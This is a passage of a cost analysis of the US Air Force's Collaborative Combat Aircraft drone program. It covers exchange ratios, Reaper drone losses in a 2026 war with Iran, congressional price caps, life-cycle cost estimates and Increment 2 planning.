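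Counting lost CCAs could completely change the exchange ratio. Suppose that without drones the US loses 10 fighters and destroys 20 enemy aircraft, a ratio of 2 to 1. With drones it loses 5 fighters and 35 CCAs and destroys 40 enemy aircraft. The ratio is then 8 to 1 if only crewed losses count, or 1 to 1 if CCA losses count too. If a fighter costs $100 million and a CCA $27 million, the US loses $50 million in aircraft per enemy plane destroyed without drones and about $36 million with them. In this hypothetical example the drones are worth having, and they save five crews, but the improvement is much smaller than it appears from the 8-to-1 ratio.

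### The Reaper losses of 2026

The MQ-9 Reaper, a slow, propeller-driven drone that crews fly by remote control, is the closest real test of how combat losses affect a drone fleet. It costs $30–50 million depending on its sensors and weapons, according to *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Even the cheapest version costs about as much as the upper end of the CCA price goal.

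The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had already shown how vulnerable the Reaper drone was. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they shot down 17 over nine years. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026), an Antiwar.com article, reports more than 20 losses in 2024 and 2025 alone.

Losses were far higher in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. By August the US had lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the 185 that the Air Force and Marine Corps had owned before the war. The Marines had lost none of their 20, so the Air Force had lost about 27% of its Reapers. At $30 million each, the 45 were worth $1.35 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, also lists 45 Reapers among 81 US aircraft lost or damaged, but it takes the Reaper count from the August press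 report and so does not confirm it independently.

Iran did not shoot down all of the lost Reapers. An official told the Post that some crashed after their operators lost the communications link, and ABC News (2026) reported that incoming fire destroyed others on the ground. A CCA's software should make it less dependent on a link, but a parked CCA would be as exposed as a parked Reaper. The cost-per-sortie formula does not count aircraft destroyed on the ground. No one can calculate the Reaper's loss rate from the public figures without also knowing how many sorties it flew.

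The Air Force kept using the Reapers despite the losses. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* credited them with helping to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory, though the US lost an F-15E over Iran soon afterwards. The service's chief called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player", according to The EurAsian Times' *MVP of Iran War* (2026). Commanders were evidently willing to lose a $30 million drone rather than risk a crew.

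They were less comfortable with losing so much of the fleet. In May, Lt. Gen. David Tabor told the Senate that about 135 Reapers remained and that he was "concerned". General Atomics had closed the production line in 2025. Defence Industry Europe reported that the Air Force was looking for money to buy another batch, but in June The Washington Times found that Congress had no funded plan to replace the losses.

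The Pentagon then turned to cheaper aircraft. In July its Defense Innovation Unit called relying on aircraft that cost more than $30 million "unsustainable" against enemies with cheap air defenses, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). In September Niemi said combat losses had sped up work on the Massed Modular Aircraft (McDonald, *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*, 2026).

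A CCA is faster and harder to hit than a Reaper, but China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's. Fleet size and an open production line would matter a lot. Forty-five losses would be less than 5% of a fleet of 1,000 CCAs, and a line making 150 a year could replace them in under four months. But if each CCA in a fleet of 500 flew twice a day, the fleet would lose about 77 aircraft on the first day at Sharp's higher loss rate.

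## Can the aircraft be both cheap and capable?

Taking the pilot out of a fighter also removes the life support, displays, flight controls and ejection seat, but most of the aircraft remains. In *Ready Player None?*, Sharp (2025) traces a CCA's cost to its range, speed, payload, survivability, onboard systems and expected service life. All of these add to the cost with or without a pilot aboard.

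Many of these factors also increase one another. An aircraft that must fly farther needs more fuel, a larger airframe to hold it and a stronger engine to push the extra weight, and the stronger engine burns more fuel. Missiles also add weight, and a stealthy aircraft has to carry them inside its body, which makes the body bigger. Engineers repeat the calculation until size, weight, fuel and thrust are consistent, and then say the design has closed.

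The Air Force's early requests suggested a fairly large aircraft. In September 2023 it asked companies about engines with 3,000–8,000 pounds of thrust, the range used in business jets and light military jets. Two months later an official said the first CCAs would fly about as far as current fighters. The service also expected CCAs would probably be able to refuel in the air. The War Zone's *Loyal Wingman Drone Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Defense Bill* warned that near-fighter performance could easily make the aircraft more expensive, and that refueling equipment could reduce the aircraft's advantages further.

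The Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, can cost $130 million or more, above the usual price of an F-35, even though it carries no pilot. CSIS attributed this mostly to its sensors and small production run. The CCA could become expensive for the same two reasons, because the Air Force's $20 million goal excludes the expensive sensors and two manufacturers share the orders, so each must spread its factory costs over fewer aircraft.

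### The price caps of 2023

In 2023, the House of Representatives' version of the annual defense policy bill would have set a maximum unit cost for each of three kinds of CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force ‘Very Opposed’ to Lawmakers’ Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs*.

| House category | Definition | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|
| Expendable | Built for a single use | $3 million |
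| Attritable | Reusable, with occasional combat losses acceptable | $10 million |
| Exquisite | Reusable, with losses not acceptable | $25 million |

The Senate's version had no caps. On September 11 Kendall told reporters that the Air Force was "very opposed" to the House figures. He said he did not know where the categories came from and that they did not describe what the service was doing. He wanted companies to show what their designs could do and why they were cost-effective, and the Air Force would choose on that basis.

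The upper end of Kendall's price goal, about $27.5 million by The War Zone's estimate, exceeded even the highest cap. The definitions were a bigger problem. The House reserved its $25 million cap for aircraft whose loss would be unacceptable, but Kendall wanted aircraft that the Air Force could lose "a fraction of" without much effect on operations. Under the House definitions, the CCA was therefore attritable and capped at $10 million, less than half of what he planned to pay.

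The House's price caps would have been easy to check, and they would have forced the Air Force to come back to Congress before paying more. But the House chose its numbers before the Air Force had settled what the aircraft would do. The caps also would not have limited upkeep costs, and they might have tempted the service to buy sensors or software separately to stay under the cap.

House and Senate negotiators dropped the caps that December. They also complained that neither the Air Force nor the Navy, which has its own CCA program, had "sufficiently explained" how it could afford enough aircraft. Both services had to report by May 1, 2024, on how they defined affordability.

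The final law, U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 224* (2023), requires the Air Force to give the defense committees cost tables and update them twice a year. The tables list the service's and the contractor's estimates for each of 17 items, from propulsion to spare parts. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must review each update within 60 days. The Air Force must also set a highest acceptable cost and a lowest expected cost in five categories, including the average purchase price, the annual cost of each aircraft and the cost per flight hour.

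The CCA therefore has price ceilings, but the Air Force chooses them. They cover upkeep, which the House caps did not, and the updates should show Congress early if costs start to grow. But the service can pick a ceiling it is sure to meet. The law does not require anyone to publish the tables, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding White's early cost limit was.

### Do Air Force habits make aircraft expensive?

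Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS made the critics' case in 2024. They contrasted the Valkyrie program's $3 million target with the $25–30 million that Kendall now expected to pay for a CCA, and they worried about where the CCA program was heading.

One was the Air Force's culture. They argued that the service and its main suppliers had made nearly every aircraft of the past fifty years expensive, including drones. Program managers would get many chances to make the CCA slightly better for slightly more money, and they thought taking those chances would almost always be a mistake. Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, had likewise warned against adding requirements to the aircraft "like Christmas tree ornaments." The original estimate for the F-16 was $3 million per aircraft, about $23 million in today's money. Slovakia later agreed to pay about $57 million each for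 14 newer F-16s with upgraded equipment, though foreign sales can also include training and support.

They also worried that nearly all the talk of savings was about lower performance and a shorter life, and hardly any was about more efficient factories. They compared the CCA with space launch. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, charged two to six times as much as SpaceX and insisted that its perfect safety record required those prices. Once SpaceX began to win launches, a new ULA chief executive promised to halve prices within two years and came close, without a failed launch.

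NASA also tested the cost model it shared with the Air Force on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The model predicted that development would cost almost $4 billion, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent $400 million on the Falcon 9 and its smaller predecessor combined.

If official models can be wrong by a factor of ten, an official estimate of what a CCA should cost is a poor reason to pay that much. But the comparison with SpaceX does not show that the cost of a combat jet could fall by a similar factor. SpaceX did 70% of the work itself in one California facility, whereas the F-35 has more than 1,900 suppliers in 48 states, an arrangement that Allen and Goldston blame on politics.

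The jump from $3 million to $25–30 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Valkyrie's price target never covered a fully equipped combat aircraft. CSIS accepted that $25 million might be appropriate for some combinations of weapons and sensors. It also described the House proposal as a return to $3 million, although the House would have allowed up to $25 million in its top category. By 2024 the Air Force had dropped the idea of a short service life, so the complaint about service life fits the earlier programs better than the CCA.

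In Increment 1 the Air Force did much of what the critics wanted. It avoided narrow requirements, brought in a newer company, used an existing engine and made cost a condition of winning. The warning about habits matters more now that the aircraft are flying. In March 2026 White told a conference that the Air Force was finding more uses for CCAs, and that how much they could do in place of crewed aircraft "changes the landscape of how we view cost," as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That reasoning is sound if a CCA takes over work from a fighter costing $100 million, but it could also be used to justify almost any addition to the aircraft.

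### When is a cheap aircraft a waste?

Air Force leaders had an answer to the price critics before the House proposed its caps. In December 2022, Jobe and White warned against fixing on a price at the expense of capability or reliability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders*. White repeated the point at Jobe's panel three months later, saying that an aircraft has to achieve the needed effect in battle "no matter how cheap it is," The War Zone reported. Kendall applied the same idea in demanding that companies prove their designs cost-effective.

 

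Some critics use this argument against the CCA itself. An industry official told Tirpak (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*, that CCAs will soon need some stealth to survive and are "expensive cannon fodder" without it. The remark came in a discussion of the Vectis, a stealthy CCA that Lockheed Martin hopes to sell, so it is partly a sales pitch. Defense Daily's commentary *A More Effective Alternative to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft* goes further, arguing that mass has value only if the aircraft can reach the fight, survive it and do the job, and that the CCA cannot contribute meaningfully against China.

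A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. For a single mission:

aircraft cost per missile fired = unit cost ÷ (missiles carried × share of aircraft that reach the launch point)

As an invented example, suppose a $30 million aircraft carries two missiles and 90% of the fleet reaches the launch point. The Air Force then needs $16.7 million worth of aircraft for each missile fired. A $15 million aircraft with two missiles matches that figure if 45% of the fleet reaches the launch point. The figure falls to $12.5 million if 60% gets there and rises to $25 million if 30% does. If the cheaper aircraft lacks the range to reach the launch point, it can't fire its missiles there at any price, which is White's point. But if it has the range, an aircraft at half the price can be much less survivable and still be a good deal.

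But White's principle sets no upper limit on price. To apply it, the Air Force has to decide what the aircraft must do. Sharp criticized officials for stressing the CCA's usefulness in many missions, because an aircraft that waits near Taiwan needs a different design from one that fires its weapons and leaves. Until the service decides, it can justify either design, and a wide range of prices, by citing capability.

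### What the purchase price leaves out

In *CCA Sticker Shock*, Sharp (2025) argued that even an accurate purchase price is a misleading guide to the program's cost. He predicted that Congress would eventually see the full cost, accuse the Air Force of hiding it, and perhaps trim or cancel the program.

A researcher knew of no Air Force estimate of the aircraft's operating and support costs that had been released, so he surveyed 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks in January 2025. Their answers varied widely. The most common view was that development and purchase would make up 60% of the life-cycle cost and operating and support 40%, but others put the operating and support share as high as two-thirds. The experts expected the aircraft to last about ten years.

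Sharp then modeled a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with ten-year lives and no losses, at three unit costs and two levels of upkeep. In simplified form:

life-cycle cost = (development + number of aircraft × unit cost) ÷ share spent on development and purchase

His published totals imply about $12 billion for development. The total in the middle row below comes from applying the formula to his middle price. The other totals are his own, in 2024 dollars.

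| Unit cost | Purchase of 1,000 aircraft | Total if upkeep is 40% | Total if upkeep is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $9 billion | $35 billion | $55 billion |
| $23 million | $23 billion | about $58 billion | about $88 billion |
| $37 million | $37 billion | $80 billion | $125 billion |

Even the $9 million aircraft costs $35–55 million over its life. The upkeep figures are the weakest part of the model. They rise automatically with the cost of development and purchase, and range from $1.4 million to $7.5 million per aircraft per year. Sharp based them on experts' expectations rather than a count of flying hours, mechanics and repairs.

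The Air Force says CCAs will need much less upkeep than crewed fighters. According to September 2025 talking points quoted by Tirpak, they will fly fewer hours, need simpler logistics and cost less to support. Most operational training would take place in simulators. Beale Air Force Base in California would host the aircraft that fly regularly, and the others could be stored in crates, possibly at forward bases.

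This is plausible, because much of a fighter's peacetime flying is to keep its pilot in practice, which software does not need. In the $23 million case with the lower upkeep share, upkeep comes to about $23 billion. Halving it would cut the total from $58 billion to about $47 billion. Even with no upkeep, development and purchase would cost $35 billion, about 50 percent more than the aircraft alone.

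The fleet must still do some flying. Fighter pilots need some practice with real CCAs, mechanics need aircraft to work on, and engineers have to test new software. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) discusses the difficulty of storing and moving hundreds of large drones, and suggests that Congress could ask for a report on storage and upkeep. Sharp points to the Lightning Bug, a Vietnam War reconnaissance drone that turned out to need an expensive midair retrieval system, as well as crewed escort and support aircraft.

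If CCAs rarely fly, their fixed costs will be spread over few hours, so the cost per flight hour called for in the 2023 law will look high. The annual cost per aircraft will be the better guide.

The CCA is still affordable at these prices. Sharp expected it to take less than 5% of Air Force spending over ten years. But from about 2028 it competes with several other new aircraft for purchase money. He judged that a price above $20–30 million would probably leave too little for the crewed aircraft the service plans to buy, and that the CCA would be easy to cut because it has fewer established defenders.

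### Increment 2: cheaper or better?

The Air Force faces the same choice again in Increment 2. It first planned a stealthy, high-end aircraft but reconsidered after wargames showed that large numbers of low-end CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine doesn't give the prices, ranges or loss rates of the drones in those games, and the result depends on them. The Mitchell Institute's players wanted a mix of cheap and more capable drones.

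Officials' price expectations for Increment 2 fell as the concept changed. In early 2025 Kendall thought a price 20–30% above Increment 1's "would not be outrageous." The War Zone's *Air Force's Next Batch Of Collaborative Combat Drones Could Be Less 'Exquisite'* converted this to roughly $25–36 million. Kunkel, by then in charge of the service's force design and wargaming, expected a range of options but thought the result would probably be closer to the low end, and he was also interested in drones that could operate without vulnerable bases. Later that year Meink told Tirpak he wanted Increment 2 to cost "maybe half" of $30 million. Industry officials said this would buy something more like a reusable cruise missile than a stealthy, survivable wingman.

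By July 2026 the Air Force had still not decided where its second batch of aircraft would fall in the range from cheap, attritable drones to exquisite ones. Nine companies were refining concepts, and Helfrich expected the work to take about ten more months and produce up to six closed designs, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force plans downselect for second CCA batch next year* (2026).

The engine contracts cover both ends of that range. Four teams are working on engines with 1,400–1,600 pounds of thrust, and two companies on engines with 5,000–6,000 pounds. Helfrich said that designs did not have to use either size. An aircraft built around the small engine would be much lighter and, if price follows weight, much cheaper. But according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force could tap up to 6 vendors for second increment* (2026), John Sneden, the Air Force's propulsion chief, said the service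 was not buying engines off the shelf because it expected Increment 2 to have greater needs. New engines add to development costs, which makes it harder to meet Meink's wish for a half-price aircraft unless the Air Force buys a great many.

Helfrich called the aircraft "optionally attritable", meaning that it could have a very long service life or a commander could choose to risk it. The commander can decide at the time of a mission, but the Air Force has to pay for a long service life when it buys the aircraft, so an optionally attritable aircraft costs as much to build as one that is not attritable.

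### Which jobs still need a CCA?

The Air Force is also buying cheaper machines that could do some of the same work. It plans to order nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, according to DefenseScoop, and to use them to overwhelm enemy air defenses. It also plans for the Massed Modular Aircraft to take over the Reaper's surveillance and strike missions, with 100 in service by 2029.

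A CCA is most useful where an aircraft has to keep up with fighters, carry air-to-air missiles, take new orders from a pilot during the fight and return for another load. That work requires speed, range and some ability to survive, which sets a minimum price. A CCA makes little sense for a one-way attack if a cruise missile can do it, or for a long surveillance patrol if the Reaper's successor can.

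The cheaper programs therefore weaken the case for a low-end Increment 2 more than the case for the aircraft now in production. A $15 million Increment 2 drone would cost only about $5 million more than the target price of a Massed Modular Aircraft without sensors. To justify a separate program, it would have to do something that neither the missiles nor the Reaper's successor can, such as carry air-to-air missiles into a fight at half the price of an Increment 1 aircraft. Otherwise, the Air Force would do better to buy more of the missiles and Reaper successors and keep the CCA for air combat.
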